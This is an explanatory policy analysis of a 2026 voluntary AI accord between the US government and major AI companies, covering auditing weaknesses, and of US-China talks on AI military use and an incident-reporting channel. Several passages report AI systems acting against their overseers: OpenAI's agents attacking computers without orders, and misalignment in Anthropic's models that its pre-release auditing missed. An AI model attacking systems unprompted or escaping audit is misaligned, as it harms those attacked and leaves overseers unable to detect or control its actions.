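On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is not legally binding. It includes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify what the auditors must test.

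Companies that signed an AI accord met US officials on 3 December 2026 and promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company "will aim" for its board committee to meet by 31 January. The White House statements quoted by CNA and Sputnik do not name an auditor.

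Fixed dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the companies will largely write their own standards, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company's weak controls work as intended. Even a conscientious audit may miss the problem. In a later analysis of its models' attacks, Anthropic admits that its own auditing before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

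The accord may have been a response to public alarm, a way to avoid stricter rules, or both. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The firm thinks the White House then moved the other way, towards "self-policing", while concern was still rising. At the September meeting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This suggests a commercial motive, though a company with that motive can also want its products to be safe. Open Magazine also reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

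At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. In the same speech he said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. His opposition is a serious obstacle to a federal law or a treaty while he is in office. But he or a later president could change this policy, and his administration had already restricted several models when their hacking ability worried officials.

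### Talks between the United States and China

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, one of which calls the technology "super intelligence" and the other AI. Both commit the governments to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by the end of November. Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

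Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) goes further, but does not explain what the guardrails are. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training runs or model capabilities, or establishes whether officials exchanged the testing methods Bessent had hoped for.

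The military agreement is broader than one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could make an accidental war less likely, but it concerns how governments use AI, not how companies build it. A promise to have a person approve every attack would not restrain an agent that attacks without orders, as OpenAI's agents did.

The obstacles to a stronger agreement are familiar. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that success on farm trade could build trust. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

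It isn't possible to establish why the dialogue began. It followed weeks of public calls for stricter rules on AI, but the two governments were also improving trade relations and might have added AI to the agenda anyway.

The incident channel could be useful even without agreed limits. If an American AI attacked Chinese computers by accident, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. But they would have to know about the attack first, and OpenAI was slow to notice the one in July. The channel therefore depends on how well the companies monitor their systems and on the rules that make them report what they find.
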